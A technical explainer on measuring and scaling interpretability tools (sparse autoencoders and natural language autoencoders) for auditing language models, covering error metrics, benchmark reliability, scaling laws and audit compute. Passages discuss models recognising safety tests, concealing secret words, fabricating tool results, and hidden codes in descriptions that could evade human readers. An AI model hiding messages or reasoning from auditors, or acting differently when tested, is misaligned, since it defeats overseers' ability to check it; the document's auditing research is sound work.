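$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

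It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For small errors $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to errors in each direction. This is a weighted squared error, as in the example with three components.

A simpler measure uses only the probability $p$ that a model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, and researchers report how much the loss rises when the copy replaces the original. KL divergence can detect changes that don't affect the loss, such as when the copy moves probability from one wrong token to another.

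Many papers convert the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{0} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{0} - L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. For one SAE on a small Gemma model, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists losses of 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44, which gives a score of 0.99. This score makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeros damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.95 would still score 0.90, although the model would typically give the correct token only 39 per cent of the probability it gave before.

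In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed a more demanding scale, which measures how much compute it would take to train a model whose normal loss is as high as the original model's loss with the reconstruction. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

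That figure sounds worse than it is, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12 per cent higher. On the same curve, using the Gemma SAE with a score of 0.99 would raise the model's loss to that of a model trained with about half the compute. Equivalent compute is a good guard against complacency, but it does not measure what fraction of the model's knowledge the SAE has lost.

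Newer work has not settled on this scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports the rise in loss itself and the unexplained share of variance. Comparing its SAEs with the GPT-4 result would require a curve of loss against compute for each Gemma model. The paper found that SAEs on the residual stream raise the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of individual parts of a layer, although the unexplained share of variance is about the same, so a lab cannot use that share to decide where in the model an SAE would raise the loss least. The larger rise in loss is not surprising, since the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have contributed.

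FVE can also understate the benefit of more training. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on the small open Pythia models, describes an SAE with an FVE of 0.96 whose reconstructions raised the loss by 76 per cent. Too little training probably explains part of that increase. On a smaller Pythia model, training an SAE on five times as many tokens cut the rise in loss from 66 to 33 per cent, while FVE improved only from 0.81 to 0.86. The estimates are noisy, with one training run per setting, but a lab tracking only FVE could easily have decided that the extra compute was not worth it.

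### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2's residual stream with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. He reported that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. If SAEs systematically lose what the model most relies on, spending more compute to reduce squared error might not help much.

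Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test and confirmed the result, but argued that the comparison was unfair. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space lies mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary, and the model is less sensitive to those. They therefore also moved activations along the difference between two other real activations, and along the difference between two artificial ones with realistic variances and correlations. Errors of the same size in these directions generally changed predictions about as much as SAE errors did. The match was close in the middle layer they studied most and less consistent in other layers.

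So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful, at least in GPT-2. But two errors of equal size can still affect the model very differently, so squared error alone is not a reliable measure. Gao and colleagues found that squared error and KL divergence were regularly related when they varied the size of the SAE and kept the number of active features fixed, but the relationship could break down when they changed the number of active features after training. Within one family of SAEs, squared error can stand in for the change in predictions, but a lab should check this again whenever it changes the design.

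A lab can also train SAEs directly to reduce the change in the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune some of their SAEs on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence. This reduces the error that affects predictions, but it does not guarantee better features. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained mainly to preserve predictions and found that their features influenced GPT-2's output no more than those of ordinary SAEs. Such an SAE might get the right predictions by causing the later layers to perform a different computation from their normal one.

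A copy of a model can predict the model's outputs perfectly on a test and still lack something an auditor wants to know about. If the model has recognised a safety test but would write the same next token without recognising it, a copy that lacks this recognition has no measurable error on that token. Tests on ordinary text will contain few cases where the recognition changes the output.

### Lower error without truer explanations

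Two explanations can have the same error but different contents. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by how much removing each one raised the loss. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE. Among 50 features picked at random, only 19 to 27 had no close match.

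The dominant direction is again the cause. An SAE can build it from one feature or from many different combinations, and squared error does not favour any of them. In GPT-2, a small extra penalty on feature strengths raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 6 to 95 per cent, and changed the error outside the dominant direction by less than 1 per cent. An auditor who used the original ranking to learn what GPT-2 relies on would mostly have been studying features that ranked highly by chance in one training run.

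Features can also keep changing after the error has levelled off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), the reconstruction error of SAEs on a small arithmetic model levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. If large models behave similarly, a lab that stops training when the error levels off will save compute but get a less reproducible dictionary.

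Runs can also agree and still be wrong, since they may all merge the same concepts. Mencattini and colleagues show how this can happen in a simulation with four known concepts and an SAE that has only three features. The features start close to single concepts and rotate towards mixtures during training. In this simulation, more training makes the SAE's reconstruction more accurate but its features less faithful to the concepts.

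### How an NLA learns to write, and what its error rewards

An NLA's explanations are prose, so an auditor can check some of them directly. The describing model receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token. The rebuilding model has the target model's layers up to the one under study, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into $\hat{x}$.

Training starts with imitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The describing model learned to produce these lists from activations, and the rebuilding model learned to produce activations from the lists. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

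Reinforcement learning then trains the describing model to produce descriptions that lead to a smaller squared error, while the rebuilding model keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the describing model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The imitation stage strongly affects how convincing the descriptions look. Claude Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so its lists were guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases. Without this stage, however, the text in some early runs became garbled while FVE kept rising, so a low error evidently does not guarantee a readable explanation.

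To see whether a higher FVE brings better explanations, they tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activations contained. The descriptions became more informative as FVE rose, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent over all of reinforcement learning. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks. This is a good reason not to rank tools for different models by FVE, though it does not show that a lower FVE is better, because the target models differ.

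Meanwhile, the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing fell steadily. The squared error only weakly favors true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. But removing a false claim related to the text also increased it more than removing an unrelated false claim. For example, the wrong king's name may still help the rebuilding model identify the right dynasty. These differences hold on average, but they are too noisy for an auditor to use to judge whether a particular claim is true.

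The tests cover claims about the text, which a grader can check against the text itself. Auditors are usually more interested in what the model is thinking, and they have no comparable record for checking claims about that. The rate of false claims about the text is a reason to be cautious about claims about the model's thinking, but it does not measure how often those are wrong.

A description might also mislead if its wording carried a hidden code. For example, the describing model could learn to signal something through the order of its points, and the rebuilding model could learn to decode it. FVE would then be high even though a human reader would miss the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, which preserves the meaning but should disrupt a code.

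FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing descriptions to a few sentences or removing contradictions lowered it much more, but those edits also delete information. The results are good evidence against simple codes in these NLAs, but they do not rule out a code that survives paraphrase, such as a false statement that the rebuilding model has learned to interpret in its own way.

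### Averages hide rare inputs

All these measures are usually averages over many tokens. Suppose an SAE leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, and its error then becomes 25 times as large on one token in a thousand. FVE falls only from 0.80 to about 0.795, a change that few people would investigate.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compares eleven ways of storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits while training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Using fewer bits lets a lab fit a larger dictionary on the same chip. For an SAE with 262,144 features, one method used 45 per cent of the memory and ran 1.4 times as fast.

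The methods differed most on tokens at the start of a text, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times as large as usual. The SAEs had not seen these tokens in training. The critical choice was how to store the optimiser's running averages, which the training procedure keeps for every weight in order to decide how far to adjust it:

| Storage of the running averages | Error on start-of-text tokens, relative to full precision |
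|---|---|
| 32 bits, with 16-bit weights | 0.99 |
| 16 bits | 1.22 |
| 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small adjustments are preserved on average instead of being rounded away every time. This removed most of the damage and added about 1.6 per cent to the time per step at the largest dictionary size.

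The standard benchmark showed almost no sign of a problem. On 113 classification tasks, switching to 8-bit integers lowered the average score by 0.0027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is less than the 0.0056 variation between full-precision runs with different seeds. On ordinary tokens, FVE fell only from 0.815 to 0.806.

More training compute did not fix the problem. In a separate set of twelve SAEs, all using 8-bit integers, the error on start-of-text tokens ranged from 8 to 5,508 times the error on ordinary tokens. This ratio tended to increase with dictionary size and the amount of training data, while the benchmark scores differed by at most 0.017. The ratio also rose at full precision, from 2.8 to 17, when the dictionary became four times as large.

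These results come from one layer in each of two small models, and they concern large activations, which are not the same as rare concepts such as deception. Unfamiliar tokens with small activations caused no comparable failure. Still, the study shows that a method can pass the usual tests and fail badly on a recognisable class of inputs. A lab can correct an inflated FVE by leaving out massive activations, which makes the average more informative about ordinary tokens, but it then needs a separate test for the tokens it left out.

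### How reliable are the benchmarks?

If error is an imperfect guide, a lab might choose its SAE by testing directly whether the features are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the most widely used set of such tests. Chanin ran the tests repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked how scores changed as SAEs trained, and tried several of the tests on artificial data whose true features he knew.

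Two tests did especially badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the related features. On the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, but at the standard setting it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off features for one category harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others. At the standard setting, its scores were essentially uncorrelated with how closely the features matched the true ones. With 500 features switched off at a time, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

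Other tests were steadier, but most could not distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Many of the others ranked a different variant first for each seed. Reconstruction error gives consistent rankings, which helps explain why researchers keep relying on it even though it is an incomplete guide to the quality of an explanation.

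A test can give consistent scores and still mislead. When Chanin repeated AutoInterp, the automated test of feature descriptions, on one SAE, its scores varied by only 0.5 per cent. He could not check it against true features, because it needs real text, and it was among the worst-performing measures in the test by Mencattini and colleagues. The most reliable test overall was sae-probes, which measures how well a few features can classify text, but two single-run scores on it still have to differ by about 0.008 before the difference means much.

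A lab can reduce this noise by training several SAEs from different seeds and averaging their scores, but three SAEs take three times the training compute. Averaging also doesn't correct for a weakness that all of them share. In the Goodfire study, which already used three seeds for the main comparison, the sae-probes benchmark missed the failure on large activations.

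## How fast do explanations improve as compute is added?

More compute usually reduces an explanation's error, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Suppose the error left by a lab's tool, as a share of the variance, follows this curve:

$$E(C) = 0.1 + 0.3\,C^{-0.3}$$

Here $C$ is compute in some convenient unit, and the curve is a power law that falls towards a floor. The numbers are invented, but researchers have fitted curves of this shape to real SAEs.

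| Compute | Error | Reduction per extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.00004 |

Each tenfold increase in compute halves the part of the error above the floor, and no budget gets the error below 0.1. The floor is hard to detect from small budgets. A lab that had measured only the first two points, and assumed a power law with no floor, would expect an error of 0.10 at 1,000 units but get 0.14. The lab needs to know both how steep its curve is and where the floor lies, and it needs measurements over a wide range of budgets to tell the two apart.

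### The scaling laws of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes for different lengths of time. The lowest training loss at each compute budget fell approximately as a power law in compute. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used this result to decide how long to train their SAE with 34 million features.

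Gao and colleagues found a similar power law for squared error on GPT-4, and the fit improved substantially when they added a floor. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula to the error that remained with $n$ features in the dictionary and $k$ active at a time:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term is the floor. With 128 active features, the floor is 0.18, and the formula gives an error of 0.28 for a dictionary of 1 million features and 0.23 for one of 16.8 million. No dictionary would therefore remove most of the larger one's error at that sparsity. Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which is much harder to model than features.

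Part of the gain from a larger dictionary also comes from a longer description. Identifying one of 16.8 million features takes 24 bits, compared with 20 for one of a million, so Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is not quite fair.

Larger models are harder to explain. Within the GPT-4 family, with $k$ held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A lab that bases its audit budget on a curve measured on a smaller model will probably set the budget too low.

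Some measured curves are much flatter than the invented one above. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies SAEs to embeddings of astrophysics and machine learning papers, where each embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a whole text. The error fell as a power of compute, with exponents between −0.11 and −0.16, so halving it takes about 76 to 550 times as much compute.

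### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

A dictionary's average error does not show which concepts it contains. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data.

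In an SAE with $N$ live features, a concept that occurred roughly once in $N$ tokens had about an even chance of getting its own feature. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was around once in 12 million tokens. For the same chance, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

The rule has two limits. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because other features can identify it in combination. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The test covered only concepts with unambiguous one-word names, but an auditor may be looking for something like "hiding a mistake from the user", whose frequency is much harder to count.

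The compute needed to find rarer concepts rises quickly, because training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, the tokens must grow in proportion to the features, and a concept ten times as rare takes a hundred times the compute. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for the error to level off grew more slowly, as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. They add that this cannot continue indefinitely, since each feature would be trained on fewer and fewer examples.

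### Where the returns stall

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an average of 32 active features. Their fitted curve is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N^{-0.477}$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size in thousands and $N$ is the number of training activations in millions, with a discount for activations that the SAE sees repeatedly. The second term is the loss from too small a dictionary, and the third is the loss from too little training. The best SAE, with 128,000 features and 1.28 billion activations, reached an FVE of 0.72. By the formula, making both eight times as large would take 64 times the compute and bring the FVE to about 0.74, although that is far outside the range they measured.

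Gao and colleagues' formula gives a similar ceiling of 0.80 for GPT-4 with 32 active features. Both ceilings depend on the number of active features. In one comparison by Koriagin and colleagues, an SAE of a different design with about 100 active features reached 0.76, while SAEs with the same dictionary size and 32 active features reached 0.68. A lab can therefore exceed such a ceiling by allowing more active features, but the explanation is then longer and takes people more time to read.

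The curve also varies between layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a separate curve to each layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs that Google had published. Larger dictionaries helped most near the start of the model and about five-sixths of the way through, and less in the middle layers and at the very end. Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4 at five-sixths of its depth, so their law may overstate the gains in the middle layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layers because they expected to find abstract features there.

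Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. Activations may lie close to a curved surface, but a few features can only represent a flat piece of space, so some error remains, as when flat tiles cover a globe. They tested this on 150 artificial surfaces. A surface's number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

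The evidence from Gemma itself is weaker. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and the amount of training varied with the size. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor for only six layers. The order of those floors matched the theory, but six layers are too few to establish it.

A larger dictionary can reduce error without finding more concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as an allocation problem, in which each additional feature goes wherever it reduces the total loss most. If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and a larger dictionary captures rarer concepts. But some concepts have a continuous shape, called a manifold. The day of the week, for example, might correspond to a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its loss on a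 circle by dividing it into ever shorter arcs, with a feature for each.

Suppose that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving $m$ features to a concept reduces its loss to $m^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the SAE does better by dividing common concepts further than by learning rare ones. The number of concepts it finds then grows only as

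$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds five times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts because so many of the features were used on a single manifold. The loss follows a power law whether or not this happens, so a smooth scaling curve does not rule it out.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They try to estimate $\alpha$ from how often features are active in Google's SAEs, but they treat the measured slopes of 0.57 to 0.74 as $\alpha$, when by their own definition the slope is $1 + \alpha$. Their best evidence suggests that real SAEs avoid the problem, because the SAEs stopped after about two features per dimension when the artificial manifolds varied in intensity as well as position, as real features seem to.

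Two other results suggest the problem is mild at current sizes. The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found kept pace with the number of live features in all three of their SAEs. On a toy task with a known, limited number of features, Bereska and colleagues saw the feature count level off as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Neither result covers a dictionary of a billion features, about 80 times the number of live features in the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues tested.

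### How NLAs improve with training

After the imitation stage, an NLA's FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps adds about the same amount. In the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, FVE rose from 0.3 or 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8. If an NLA had an FVE of 0.55 after 100 steps and 0.70 after 1,000, it would need 10,000 steps to reach 0.85. The same trend would reach 1, a perfect copy, after 100,000 steps, so it must flatten before then.

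Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so the run took at most about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the full training procedure may be too expensive for the largest models.

More training does not always make an NLA more useful for auditing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them repeatedly on questions with known answers. In one test, the NLA had to reveal a secret word that the model was trained to conceal. In another, it had to show whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. Other tests covered things the model could infer from a text but was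 bad at reporting, such as the native language of an essay's writer.

Every score rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. Between steps 100 and 500, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and naming concepts researchers had injected into the activations. They made no further progress on misleading hints or on predicting the age of a blog's author. They got worse at dating old books and identifying the method behind a mathematical answer, even though their reconstructions kept improving.

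Bazzani and Mossing offer a plausible reason for the decline, which is that training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and quoting the text may help more than describing what the model has concluded from it. Other tests may have stayed flat because the activations don't contain much more of the information being tested for. Either way, four-fifths of the training steps had mixed effects. A lab could save copies of the NLA at several points in training and use tests like these to choose among them, which would take far less compute than training another NLA.

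Changing the design helped on most of the tests. Bazzani and Mossing gave the NLA activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a learned summary of earlier positions in the text. They then added 50 training steps that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

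### What would an SAE for every layer cost?

An SAE's encoder and decoder each have about $d \times F$ parameters, where $d$ is the width of the activation and $F$ is the number of features. At six operations per parameter for each training token, training on $T$ tokens takes about

$$12 \times d \times F \times T$$

operations. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features (here taken as 16.8 million), on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4. If it were 8,192, the formula would give

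$$12 \times 8{,}192 \times 1.68 \times 10^{7} \times 4 \times 10^{10} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{22}$$

An SAE on every layer of a hundred-layer model would take $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 7 per cent of a training run of $10^{26}$.

The compute actually needed could be lower or higher than this estimate. Only a few features are active on each token, and software that skips the others does little more than the encoder's first pass, which is about a sixth of the total computation. That would reduce the 7 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the estimate covers only one successful run per layer. It leaves out trial runs to choose the settings, repeated runs with different seeds, and retraining after the model changes.

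Finding very rare concepts takes much more compute. A dictionary of a billion features is about 60 times as large as the one in the estimate. If the number of tokens also has to grow 60-fold, training an SAE on a single layer takes $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, more than twice as many as training the model itself. If the number of tokens grows only as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features, it takes $5.6 \times 10^{25}$. A lab can therefore train SAEs for common concepts on every layer, but it can't expect to find every concept that occurs once in a billion tokens by enlarging a general dictionary.

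Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computation. At two bytes per number, the activations for 40 billion tokens take up 655 terabytes for one layer and 66 petabytes for a hundred. This scale is realistic. Google reports that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to produce Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The hundred SAEs in the estimate would together have about 27 trillion parameters.

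### Training once, reading many times

A lab trains a tool once but pays to use it on every activation it reads. For an SAE with the dimensions above, and an NLA for a model that uses 100 billion parameters, the costs are roughly these:

| What the lab reads | Operations per token | Operations for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen SAE feature | $1.6 \times 10^{4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
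| All 16.8 million SAE features | $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| An NLA description | $10^{14}$ | $10^{23}$ |

Describing a billion tokens with an NLA, or 100,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, would take more compute than training the SAE. Computing every SAE feature takes about as much compute as running the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply an NLA to every token while a lab trains a model with reinforcement learning. They put the practical limit for a single transcript at around 10,000 tokens, which is shorter than many transcripts in real audits. An NLA generates 500 tokens per activation, so a transcript of that length produces 5 million tokens of description.

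Auditors can save compute by reading only some positions, which works better when the information is spread widely. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLA descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Even at 14 per cent, reading ten positions would reveal the word 78 per cent of the time if the positions were independent.

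Some information appears in only one place in a transcript, so a random sample of tokens can miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the statement took up a small part of a long response. If such a passage takes up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 random tokens have only an 18 per cent chance of including any of it.

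Averaging activations can also save compute. Bazzani and Mossing averaged neighbouring activations and had the NLA describe the average, so that one description could cover up to 256 tokens. In a test where a tool was broken and the model made up the tool's results, moderate averaging made the NLA's descriptions more likely to reveal the fabrication, because the signal was present throughout the made-up passage. Averaging over more tokens than the passage contained weakened the signal. For secret words, which appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn, any averaging made the results worse. An auditor who does not know what to look for would have to try averaging over different numbers of tokens.

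The same idea can make SAE results shorter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. If 100 features are active at a time, a 500-token turn produces 100 active features to read instead of 50,000. A language model judge preferred the averaged features 77 per cent of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to identify the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features, against 95 per cent with those from an ordinary SAE. The averaged features therefore seem better for an overview, and the ordinary ones for finding a specific detail.

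### Getting more from the same compute

Some methods lower the whole curve, so a lab gets a better explanation for the same compute. One is to improve the SAE's encoder, which loses accuracy because it chooses features in a single pass instead of searching for the best set. Researchers call this loss the amortisation gap.

The superposition example also shows this problem. Its three directions, 120 degrees apart, are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose the encoder computes how far an activation points along each direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the encoder's output is correct. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the encoder outputs a strength of 0.5 for each.

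Changing the encoder's weights cannot fix this. To report the first property correctly in every pair, its first output would have to respond to $d_1$ but not to $d_2$ or $d_3$. The three directions add up to zero, so an output that doesn't respond to $d_2$ or $d_3$ can't respond to $d_1$ either. A search, however, can try combinations and would find that $d_1 + d_2$ matches exactly.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that the standard encoder in a sparse autoencoder cannot accurately recover the right features even in cases where another method can. In the paper's experiments, more sophisticated encoders did substantially better for little extra compute, and on language models they also produced more interpretable features. If the extra compute stays small for dictionaries with millions of features, a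 lab that is getting smaller improvements from added compute would probably gain more from a better encoder than from a larger dictionary.

A lab can also collect fewer activations and reuse them during training. Koriagin and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples and varied how many distinct activations they used. With 1.28 billion examples in total, an SAE with 16,000 features did nearly as well on 20 million activations, each used 64 times, as on activations that were never repeated. An SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 million, each used eight times. In both cases, this is about 1,250 distinct activations per feature.

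A concept just common enough to get its own feature would occur about 1,250 times in such a collection under Templeton and colleagues' rule, so reuse probably loses few concepts that the dictionary would otherwise have contained. Reuse cannot help with a concept that is missing from the collection, so a lab looking for something rare should make sure that its collection includes examples.

Better software reduces the time needed to collect activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified a program for serving language models so that it also saves activations. The company collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, in six hours on ten machines with eight chips each. A simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. The activations came from a single layer and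 filled about 33 terabytes after compression.

Restricting the dictionary to one domain can in principle save far more compute. Suppose a concept in virology occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in a million tokens of virology papers. By the same rule, a dictionary trained on those papers would need about a million live features to include it, instead of a billion. If the training data also shrinks a thousandfold, the compute falls by a factor of a million.

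There is little direct evidence for specialised dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of equal size with equal compute, each on a single domain. Tested on their own domains, the SAEs reached an FVE of 0.72 for Python code, 0.68 for web text and 0.67 for mathematics. The researchers did not test a general dictionary on the same code, so the higher score for code may only mean that code is easier to reconstruct. An audit that uses only specialised dictionaries also depends on someone choosing the right domains in advance.

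A different way to restrict an explanation is to describe only what has changed since the model's predecessor. If the change in each number of an activation has a sixteenth of the variance of the number itself, then by Shannon's formula for Gaussian data, describing the change takes 2 fewer bits per number at the same error, as long as that error is smaller than the variance of the change. This saving depends on having a good explanation of the earlier model, and the difference will not show anything dangerous that both models share.

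A lab may also be able to reuse the predecessor's tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained for an original model lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions. The descriptions of the twelve models with secret words also came from NLAs trained on the original models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training a new NLA for each fine-tuned copy would take more compute than the audit. These results concern light fine-tuning, so a lab should check how well an old NLA works before relying on it after months of further training.

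The most radical option is to train the model itself to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each part of the model connects to only a few others. The parts responsible for a simple task were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would need $10^{28}$ to $10^{29}$, whereas adding an SAE to every layer of the ordinary model would take about 7 per cent more compute.

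## When should an audit stop, and where should the next unit of compute go?

Even if a lab has measured how fast a tool improves with compute, it may not know when to stop using the tool or whether the next hour of compute would do more good elsewhere. In the 1980s, computer scientists studied both questions for robots and medical programs that had to act before finishing their calculations. Their results are well established for problems such as planning and scheduling, but applying them to audits is an extrapolation that works better for some parts of an audit than for others.

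### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Dean and Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) for a procedure that can return an answer whenever it is interrupted, and whose answers improve in a regular way the longer it computes. In their example, a robot must identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available depends on the belt's speed and how many objects it carries.

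A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computing time. A procedure with a one-shot profile returns nothing useful until a fixed time and does not improve after that. A profile with diminishing returns keeps rising, but its slope never increases. If every task has diminishing returns, a scheduler can divide the time almost optimally by cutting it into short slices and giving each slice to the task whose curve is steepest at the point it has reached.

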